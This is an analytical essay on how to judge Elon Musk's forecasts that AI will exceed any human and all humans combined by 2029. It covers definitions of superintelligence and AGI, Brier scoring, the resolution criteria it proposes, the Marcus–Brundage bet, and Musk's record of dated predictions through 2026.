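# Forecasts of superintelligence by 2029: how to assess them

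## The prediction and the ideas needed to judge it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would clearly outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People who study AI disagree about whether anyone will build it in the next few years, in the next few decades or at all. Several heads of technology companies have nevertheless predicted when it will arrive, and some of their dates are close to 2029. The best-known of these forecasts comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and sells his own AI model, Grok.

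### Musk's post of March 2024

Musk made the forecast on X on 13 March 2024, according to Modern Ghana's *AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029*. He was replying to a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil repeated his long-standing view that AI would match any person by 2029. "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year," Musk wrote. He added, "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined." Both sentences appear, with Kurzweil's remarks, in FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*.

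Musk's post makes two claims. The any-human claim is that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. The all-humans claim is that it will be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2029. An AI that is smarter than everyone combined is also smarter than each person, so for any given date the all-humans claim cannot be the more probable of the two. A miss in 2025 would not by itself refute the 2029 claim, but it would leave less than the four years Musk allowed for getting from the first level to the second.

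"Next year" in the post means the year after Musk made the statement, so the date moves whenever he repeats the prediction. He did so within a month, when Fortune (2024) reported his guess as "around the end of next year". Retellings can change the phrase to "the following year", which some readers take to mean the year after 2029. They would then understand the forecast to be that AI reaches human level around 2029 and surpasses humanity in 2030. Whether that is plausible depends on how fast AI would advance after reaching human level. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) first estimated when human-level AI might arrive and then separately asked how long the further step to superintelligence would take.

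### Superintelligence and AGI

The modern definitions come from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

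Bostrom's 1998 definition keeps Good's standard of comparison, the cleverest individual, and specifies how broad the superiority must be. A superintelligence is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open how the intellect is built, so either a single computer or a network of them could qualify. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they do things that no individual can, Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they are worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

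In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Newspapers now tend to use the wording of the nonprofit behind the appeal, the Future of Life Institute, whose *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all". The difference is large, because an AI could beat every human at most tasks and still fail at some that a child can do.

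"All humans" is ambiguous too, since it can mean each human in turn or everyone working together. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, uses the second, stronger sense as an example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He imagines a cluster of AIs "smarter than all of humanity together" and remarks that this would certainly count as superintelligence. He treats that standard as sufficient but doesn't say it is necessary.

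*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group at Google DeepMind, reserves the term artificial superintelligence for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, it imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The AI has to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The paper fixes the year of the technology because tools make people more capable. If the humans could use any tools they could devise, the comparison would have no fixed level, and in the limit they could build a superintelligence and let it do the work. Of all these definitions, this one comes closest to Musk's "all humans combined", though tens of thousands of experts are far fewer than eight billion people.

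AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a lower bar. The term usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, but the people who use it set the level differently:

- Genewein and colleagues mean roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".
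- OpenAI's definition, which *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists among many others, is economic: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Hendrycks and colleagues also turned their definition into a score. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, gave each a weight of 10%, and tested AI models with tasks modelled on psychologists' tests for people. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. They point out that the overall score can mislead when abilities are this uneven, because a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by an inability to store new memories. The unevenness also makes "smarter than" ambiguous in any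 forecast, since a model can be far ahead of a person in one ability and far behind in another.

On this scale, Musk's any-human claim is more ambitious than it first sounds. If "smarter" covers the whole range of thought, an AI smarter than any single human is very nearly Good's ultraintelligent machine, not just AGI, and Musk predicted it in less than two years. Kurzweil's forecast that AI will match any person is a little lower on the scale, and a median-human AGI is much lower still. Two people who both say "2029" can therefore be predicting very different capabilities.

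### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

Musk wrote "probably" twice and gave no number. The word could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance, so it is hard to hold anyone to it. A probabilistic forecast states a number, such as a 20% chance that a given event happens by the end of 2029. A single outcome does not prove such a forecast right or wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen regularly.

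An observer can check a forecaster's calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier checked the calibration of weather forecasters in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He grouped 85 forecasts of rain by their stated probability and compared each group with the weather that followed. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but rain came after only half of the forecasts that had put its chance at 80% or more.

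Brier needed a series of forecasts to see this, because he could have learned very little from one outcome. Suppose two people each make forecasts with 90% confidence. One is well calibrated and misses one in ten, while the other is overconfident and misses half. A single miss is five times as likely to come from the overconfident person, so it is some evidence against a forecaster, but the calibrated person sometimes misses too. After ten forecasts, the two are much easier to tell apart. The calibrated person would miss five or more in about one such series in 600, and the overconfident person in about six in ten. This arithmetic assumes that the forecasts are independent. A forecaster who repeats one claim every year with a new date has not made ten independent forecasts, because a single mistaken belief can make them all wrong.

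Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. This one miss doesn't show whether he was badly calibrated or just unlucky, because someone who gives many predictions a 55% chance should expect nearly half of them to fail.

The usual measure of forecasts bears Brier's name. In its common modern form the Brier score of a single forecast is

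(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. A 90% forecast that fails scores 0.9² = 0.81. A 60% forecast that fails scores 0.6² = 0.36, less than half as much. When the event does happen, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 60% forecast 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever occurs. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures.)

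Because the error is squared, a forecaster who exaggerates should expect a worse score. Suppose she believes that an event has a 60% chance. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, a forecaster who believes p and announces q adds (q − p)² to her expected score, so the score is lowest when she says what she thinks. Brier wanted this result. He complained that forecasters hedged or played the system under other schemes of verification, and he wrote that anyone who stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be fooling only himself.

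The rule penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong, whether they were for or against the claim. Someone who gives the all-humans claim 90% will score 0.81 if 2029 passes without such an AI, and someone who gives it 5% will score about 0.90 if the AI arrives.

### The outside view and the inside view

A base rate is the frequency with which similar events have happened before, and the set of past cases used to calculate it is the reference class. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can still do better than guess. In a small example of Brier's, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, which is better than saying "50%" every time. The actual forecaster, who could tell the occasions apart to some degree, scored a little under 0.10.

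A reference class is harder to find for superintelligence than for rain, because no case of superintelligence exists. Possible classes include Musk's own dated predictions, dated predictions by technology executives generally, and forecasts of human-level AI since Good's time. Each gives a different base rate and leaves out something that matters. For instance, executives' promises about products depend partly on their own firms' schedules, unlike a forecast about the whole field of AI.

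The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out how forecasters should use reference classes. They separated distributional evidence, which is how similar cases turned out, from singular evidence, which is the particulars of the case at hand. Forecasters now call reliance on the first the outside view and reliance on the second the inside view. People drawn into the details of a case tend to neglect the record of similar ones, which makes their predictions too extreme and too precise. In their chapter in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1982), Kahneman and Tversky argue that the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain a good deal of information but err in predictable directions, so forecasters should correct them rather than discard them. The forecaster starts with the reference class and the spread of its outcomes, then takes the expert's own estimate and moves it towards the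 class average. The adjustment is larger when such estimates have proved less reliable.

Fortune took the outside view of Musk's forecast by comparing it with his earlier promises of self-driving cars. Genewein and colleagues take the inside view. They multiply the yearly gains from better chips (about 1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), and conclude that the computing power effectively available to AI grows roughly tenfold a year. The outside view relies on base rates, which respond slowly when something new is happening, so anyone who relied on them alone would have been late to recognise every technology that did arrive. A growth rate does not account for obstacles that nobody has met yet, and it does not by itself show how much a tenfold increase in computing power would increase intelligence.

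The assessment first turns both of Musk's claims into questions that a judge could settle. It then takes the outside view, which covers the record of Musk and other technology leaders and how often technology predictions miss. The inside view follows, covering measured trends in AI performance and how quickly AI could accelerate its own development. Finally, the assessment compares these findings with surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms, and combines everything into a single probability.

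## Turning the prediction into questions that can be settled

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was smarter than any single human at chess, but it could do nothing else. Machines like this led some researchers to adopt the term "artificial general intelligence" for the broad ability that a chess computer lacks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

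Today's models can do a far wider range of tasks than Deep Blue, but their abilities are still uneven. The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy says they solve complex maths problems and then struggle with "some very dumb problems", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the AI model of his employer Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. People disagree about what else such a system can do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models able to do this still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

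It is unclear which of these abilities count towards being "smarter". In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%" and expected AGI within a couple of years, R&D World reported. Mitchell told CBS News that AI was "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Brockman and Mitchell could agree on every test result and still disagree about how close AI is to general human capabilities.

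### The choices behind a question

Anyone who turns "smarter" into a question that can be settled has to choose the tasks. A fixed list is easy to check, but developers can train their systems for it. Replying to claims that AGI already exists, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that general intelligence has historically meant flexibility in new situations and that high benchmark scores don't show it. Secret tasks are harder to prepare for, but everyone has to trust the people who set them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the fields the tasks will cover in advance and keep the tasks secret until the test.

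The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters just as much. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people can debate "which humans set the standard", and the answer affects whether an AI counts as smarter than any human. If an AI did better than 99% of people at every task, about 80 million people would still beat it on any one task. But probably nobody alive is in the top 1% at everything, so the AI would outperform each individual across the whole range. It would therefore be smarter than any single human judged on overall performance, but not if it had to beat the best human at each task, as the definition of superintelligence requires.

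The question also needs a success rate and a price. Khoja's forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* about AI that polices chess players' moves is a good example of specific wording. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Another of his forecasts, on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more, requires success only half the time. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* includes a robot that must put away the dishes without breaking anything, in less than 120% of a person's average time.

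The best-known set of tasks comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. Their terms, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical work so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. For some tasks they also require "little or no human involvement", since an AI that works from a single instruction has shown more ability than one that an expert steers for months.

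Question writers also have to decide whether a collection of specialised programs counts. The forecasting site Metaculus excludes such collections in its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which requires a "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on one test and report its progress on another. Marcus and Brundage are a little more lenient and allow some tailoring, as long as the tasks don't need ten completely separate systems.

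They also count a task as done if AI could feasibly do it at modest cost, even when nobody has tried. The Metaculus question resolves only after somebody has built the system and described it publicly, so it could stay open for years just because no company saw a reason to build an AI that passes all the tests.

Someone must decide the outcome. Metaculus accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers, which is risky when developers profit from the answer and choose their own definitions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has already said that AGI exists, but according to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Independent judges are safer, but they need rules. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* sets out principles for AI prizes, including that the public should be able to inspect the result, that a winner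 should meet an absolute standard rather than just be the best entrant that year, and that judges should follow the spirit of the rules rather than the letter.

### How existing criteria compare

Two widely cited Metaculus questions ask about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". An older wording of the first question lists its tests, and Manifold's copy of the second, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists the others. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts, uses a definition based on occupations. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, has two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), both of which Mowshowitz summarises.

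| Standard | What the AI must do | Human level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize; score 90% on Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to); reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths from images of the pages; learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Typical college-educated person | Demonstration or developers' statement; in a dispute, the question's author and two experts |
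| "First general AI system" (Manifold's copy) | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; assemble a 1:8 model Ferrari with robotic hardware; average 90% on a test of many subjects, with at least 75% in each; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first answer | At least some humans | Demonstration, developers' statement or a committee of three |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Agreement of most panelists |
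| SAR | Take over AI research | Best human researchers | No named judge |
| TED-AI | Automate all white-collar work | Top experts | No named judge |
| Marcus and Brundage | Perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Ordinary adults for four tasks, experts for two, the most proficient humans for four | Judges whom both sides accept |

An AI could pass all four tests for "weakly general AI" without being better than the best human at anything. A brilliant AI could also fail, because the Turing test among them rewards imitation, and a judge may recognize a machine because it knows more than a person would. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the AI fail. Tying a question to a particular prize is also risky. Metaculus resolved its question about the medal itself,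 *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous".

The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much higher, but it still falls short of the claim that AI will outperform any human. In a profession with a million members, about 100,000 people would still outperform an AI just above the 90th percentile. SAR requires the best human level, but in only one field. TED-AI comes closest to superintelligence because it requires that level across nearly all intellectual work.

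### Where the ten tasks stand in late 2026

Marcus and Brundage signed their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, a bettor on Brundage's side needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters thought Brundage's chances were much lower than that. In an early-2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

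The bet runs until the end of 2027, so any verdict now is provisional.

| Task | Evidence so far | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Some models accept whole films as input | There is no pass mark, and a fair test needs a film that the model has not read about |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Early-2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave 99% for success before 2030 | The answers must be reliable and go beyond the literal text |
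| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Models write fluent short biographies | They must contain no obvious inventions |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Success on selected games is only partial evidence | "Almost any" is a wide range, and the AI must also solve original puzzles in the game |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs | A lawyer at a large firm prefers Claude's writing to that of most junior colleagues | The AI may not invent a single case |
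| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of machine-checked code | An expert guided that work, and the bet allows for non-expert users |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-level books | Weaker than in mathematics, where software can check the result | The outcome depends on the judges' taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays | As for books | As for books |
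| 9. Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human involvement | The Riemann proof, and smaller proofs that AI found by itself | Marcus says that the Riemann proof needed extensive human guidance |
| 10. Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Alpöge and Claude did this for their own proof | The bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers |

If AI manages tasks 1 to 6 and task 10, that makes seven. For Brundage to win, it must also produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery at the highest human level. The bet is therefore a stricter test than "eight out of ten" suggests.

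The evidence on legal briefs is an opinion about style. Christopher Kercher of the law firm Quinn Emanuel told Fortune (2025) that Claude "writes better than most of my associates". He was speaking of an old version, and newer ones may well be better. But a brief can be clear, organised and persuasive and still cite a case that does not exist, so his remark does not settle the second half of the task. Marcus wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (November 2026) that current AI was still not trustworthy enough for many applications. He is a party to the bet, so there is reason to leave the ruling to its judges.

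Task 10 is the closest to a measurable result. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof, but someone must first translate the proof into Lean. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a workshop where people did this for the prime number theorem. One participant recalled spending five eight-hour days on the remaining pieces in the workshop's second week. AI now does such work quickly enough that Lean's timeline for June 2026 includes a public leaderboard of hard translation problems and a judge program that independently re-checks proofs.

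Marcus and Brundage softened this task after a mathematician raised concerns about it. The AI now has to translate proofs that rely only on material in existing libraries or within a few pages of them, and it must succeed on all 20 test papers. This is still demanding, because an AI with a 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would need a success rate of almost 97% per paper to have an even chance of passing.

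The evidence so far does not include a discovery that is both autonomous and paradigm-shifting. Lean's timeline records that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its system had autonomously solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People were hardly involved, but nine such proofs are not paradigm-shifting. The Riemann proof is famous enough to qualify, but a person worked on it throughout.

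### Three readings of "all humans combined"

#### Total computation

In April 2024, a month after his post, Musk explained the all-humans claim in terms of hardware. He said the total amount of "sort of sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus quotes the passage in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. No instrument measures sentience, the capacity to feel, but computing power can at least be estimated.

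Joe Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the usual figure for the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, and the estimates he takes most seriously run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. For 8 billion people the central figure gives

8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100s and that this capacity was growing about 3.3 times a year. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain. By these figures, humanity's 8 billion brains had about 530 times the capacity of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If growth continued at the same rate, the chips would reach about a fifth of humanity's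 capacity by the end of 2029 and overtake it in 2031. Using Carlsmith's low estimate for the brain, they would overtake it in 2027, and using his high estimate, in 2035. Musk assumed that AI capacity would grow at least tenfold a year. Tenfold growth from the same starting point would close the 530-fold gap in the second half of 2028.

None of these dates would mark the arrival of greater intelligence. Carlsmith's number is for hardware that would be sufficient with the right software, which may be much harder to produce. Adding up hardware also ignores how it is organised. A thousand newborn babies have far more brain in total than one physicist, but they cannot do physics. Millions of chips running copies of one model all share its blind spots. Changing the brain estimate also moves the answer by eight years, so an observer could announce the crossing or postpone it without learning anything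 new about AI.

#### Total useful output

Another way to compare AI with humanity is by how much work each does. This is closer to what people care about, but AI can exceed the human total by doing a large amount of ordinary work, none of it clever. Computers already do more arithmetic than all people together. Measuring work in money adds another problem, because AI lowers the price of the tasks it does. It could do most of the world's translation and account for little of the money spent on it.

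Output also depends on whether people use the systems they have. A very capable AI that its developer keeps in-house adds almost nothing to output. Even an AI's most impressive achievements may not raise output. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Marcus quotes, observed that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better".

#### Outperforming organised humanity

The most demanding reading compares AI with people who cooperate. It is also the most natural reading, since humanity's best work comes from research communities, companies and states, and rarely from people working separately. Nobody can run this comparison directly. Genewein and colleagues' imagined panel of experts comes closest to a usable standard, but it would also be impossible to assemble.

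Specialists in many fields publish lists of open problems, and past progress on those lists shows what organised people achieved in a given period. An AI that solved such problems much faster, across many fields, would have outperformed humanity as it actually organises itself. This record can serve as a substitute for a comparison with a humanity that devoted everything to the same problems, which has never existed.

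### Resolution criteria for Musk's claims

The all-humans claim below uses the third reading. In August 2026 Musk added a version about "anything digital", and the same test can cover it. These rules apply to all three questions:

1. Seven judges run the test. They have no financial interest in AI companies, and neither Musk nor any developer chooses them. They publish the tasks, answers and marks afterwards.
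2. The contestant is one AI system that exists by the deadline. It may run many copies of itself and use ordinary software, but its set-up stays the same for every task.
3. The judges name 20 fields in advance, including mathematics, law, fiction, negotiation and everyday practical reasoning. They set ten secret tasks in each. None requires physical work.
4. The AI receives the same instructions as a human contestant. Nobody may steer it, correct it or choose among its answers. It may check its own work, but only its first submission counts.
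5. Computing for each task may cost up to $1 million, the limit in the Marcus and Brundage bet.
6. Experts mark the work without knowing who produced it, and software checks whatever it can.
7. A developer's announcement settles nothing. If no developer submits a system, the judges rule on public evidence, and the answer is No unless that evidence clearly meets the thresholds.

The last rule favours the sceptic, since a laboratory could have a superintelligence and hide it. The opposite rule would be worse, because nobody could show that a secret system doesn't exist.

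The deadline for the any-human claim is 31 December of the year after the statement, which is the end of 2025 for Musk's original post. For each task, the judges recruit one of the world's leading specialists, who works alone for up to a month without AI. The answer is Yes if the markers prefer the AI's work on at least 180 of the 200 tasks and on at least seven of the ten tasks in every field.

The second threshold guards against uneven ability. Without it, an AI could lose every task in everyday reasoning and still win 190 out of 200. The thresholds also allow for some bad luck. If results are independent, an AI with a 95% chance of winning each contest, whatever the field, will pass about 98% of the time, while one with an 80% chance will almost never pass.

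The all-humans claim has a deadline of 31 December 2029, the more generous reading of "by 2029". The AI must pass the any-human test and then a collective one. For the collective test, the judges take lists of open problems that specialists in ten fields published around 2010 and count the share that people solved in the next ten years. They then compile similar lists of problems that are still open and give the AI a year to solve them, ending by the deadline. It may order laboratory experiments, and the cost limit does not apply. The answer is Yes if, in every field, the AI solves a larger share than people did.

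Problems that are still unsolved are probably harder than those people solved after 2010, which puts the AI at a disadvantage. But the comparison also favours the AI in one way, because only a small part of humanity ever worked on the older lists.

**The "anything digital" claim.** The deadline is the date Musk gave in his forecast. The tasks come from jobs that people do entirely at a computer, including projects that last weeks and live calls with clients. To pass, the AI must do at least 196 of the 200 tasks to the standard of a skilled professional, including at least eight of the ten in every field. It doesn't have to beat the best specialist at each task, because "anything" is a claim about breadth. An AI that succeeds at 99% of such tasks would reach 196 about 95% of the time, while one that succeeds at 95% would reach it about 3% of the time. If Musk meant *better* than any human,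 the any-human test's thresholds and opponents apply instead. That version is close to TED-AI, which Mowshowitz also describes as AI that does "all digital tasks".

### A trial run on the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so a correct proof is better than anything the leading specialists had published. It is also easy to check whether a proof is correct. Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on the code. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* points out, a checker confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Within days, Mowshowitz reported that the Lean community had verified the proof.

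The proof fails the rule against human help. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting point, though Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Researchers could test that by giving the same model the bare problem, or pairing it with someone who knows no number theory, and seeing whether it still succeeds. The proof alone doesn't show whether the model could have managed without help, or whether the computing cost less than $1 million.

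The judges might also disagree about quality. According to Marcus, the proof runs to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand Claude's parts of it. Off the Kuff reports that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. The AI wins if the task is to establish whether the hypothesis is true, but a shorter argument that people can follow might get the higher mark if the task is to explain why. The judges therefore have to specify which they want before the contest.

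Even with full credit, the proof would be one success among 200 in the any-human test and one solved problem in one field of the collective test, and it isn't evidence of ability in negotiation or fiction. In the collective test, the comparison with humanity is less lopsided than it first appears, because Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a different proof without AI. If his proof holds up, one person working alone could also do what the rest of humanity had not. Conrad, his former thesis adviser, finds it credible, although Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission.

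## What Musk and other technology leaders predicted, and what came true

### Musk's dated statements

Musk was predicting dates for AI long before his March 2024 post, and his dates moved both earlier and later. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything by about 2030 to 2040, as Mehta (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. By 2022 he was giving 2029 as the date for AGI. In the March 2024 post, he gave 2025 as the date for AI that beats any human.

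A month after the post, Musk gave an interview to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports that Musk kept his prediction of the end of 2025 and said the shortage of chips was easing. That month he also gave two versions of the all-humans claim and put both about five years away. One was about the total of "sentient compute", which is a claim about hardware. The other, which Gizmodo quotes, was an AI "smarter than all humans working together who are also using computers", which is far harder to achieve.

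In December 2024, Musk posted that the probability of AI exceeding all humans combined by 2030 was "~100%".

Musk discussed the subject at least eight times in 2026. In January, three weeks after his first deadline had passed, he spoke about it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In March he agreed with a video that said AI would surpass human intelligence within three years, according to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026). In June he posted a reply to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, which appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*. Nairametrics (2026) quotes what he told The Economist in July.

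Musk's August post came out of a conversation about hacking. Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, had written that people were running out of things AI couldn't do, and Musk replied with a date. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reproduces the exchange. In September, Musk called a forecast by the AI researcher François Chollet too conservative and gave his own date. On 22 November, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, he declared that superintelligence had already arrived, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports. Later that month he used the future tense again, in a post reproduced in AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*.

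| When and where | Wording | Target | Stated confidence | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024, X | Any human "next year"; all humans "by 2029" | End of 2025; 2029 | "Probably" for both | First missed, second open | His post |
| April 2024, Tangen interview | Any one human "around the end of next year"; all humans within five years | End of 2025; April 2029 | "My guess", "probably" | First missed, second open | Morris |
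| December 2024, X | Any human by the end of 2025; all humans by 2030 | End of 2025; 2030 | "Increasingly likely"; "~100%" | First missed, second open | His post |
| January 2026, Davos | Any human by the end of 2026 or 2027; all humans by 2030 or 2031 | 2027 at the latest; 2031 | Firm on the first, "probably" for the second | Open | Mehta, for the first date; his recorded remarks |
| March 2026, X | AI surpasses human intelligence in about three years | Early 2029 | Agreed with someone else's estimate | Open | Gizchina |
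| June 2026, X | AI "probably exceeds" the sum of human intelligence within five years | Mid-2031 | "Probably" | Open | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| July 2026, The Economist | "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" | Mid-2031 | "May" | Open | Nairametrics |
| 31 August 2026, X | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | "Will" | Open | Raj |
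| September 2026, X | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest" | "Will" | Open | Mehta |
| 22 November 2026, X | Superintelligence has arrived | Already | No doubt expressed | Disputed | El Cronista |
| Late November 2026, X | Superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans" in every field | None | "Will" | Has no deadline | AzerNEWS |

Between December 2024 and July 2026, Musk became less confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. In 2024 he put the probability of this happening by 2030 at "~100%". In 2026 he said only that it "may" happen by the middle of 2031, although the later deadline makes it at least as likely. He has not said that he withdrew the earlier forecast. If it stands and 2030 passes without such an AI, the forecast, scored as 100%, will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

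The August wording also makes clear which test applies to the "anything digital" claim. To perform "at a superhuman level," the AI would have to beat leading specialists, not just match a skilled professional.

Musk's November declaration depends on a weaker meaning of "superintelligence". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a post from the day before in which Musk credited the Riemann proof to "super intelligence". One guided proof falls far short of the usual definition. El Cronista reports that Musk did not name the model he meant or offer evidence.

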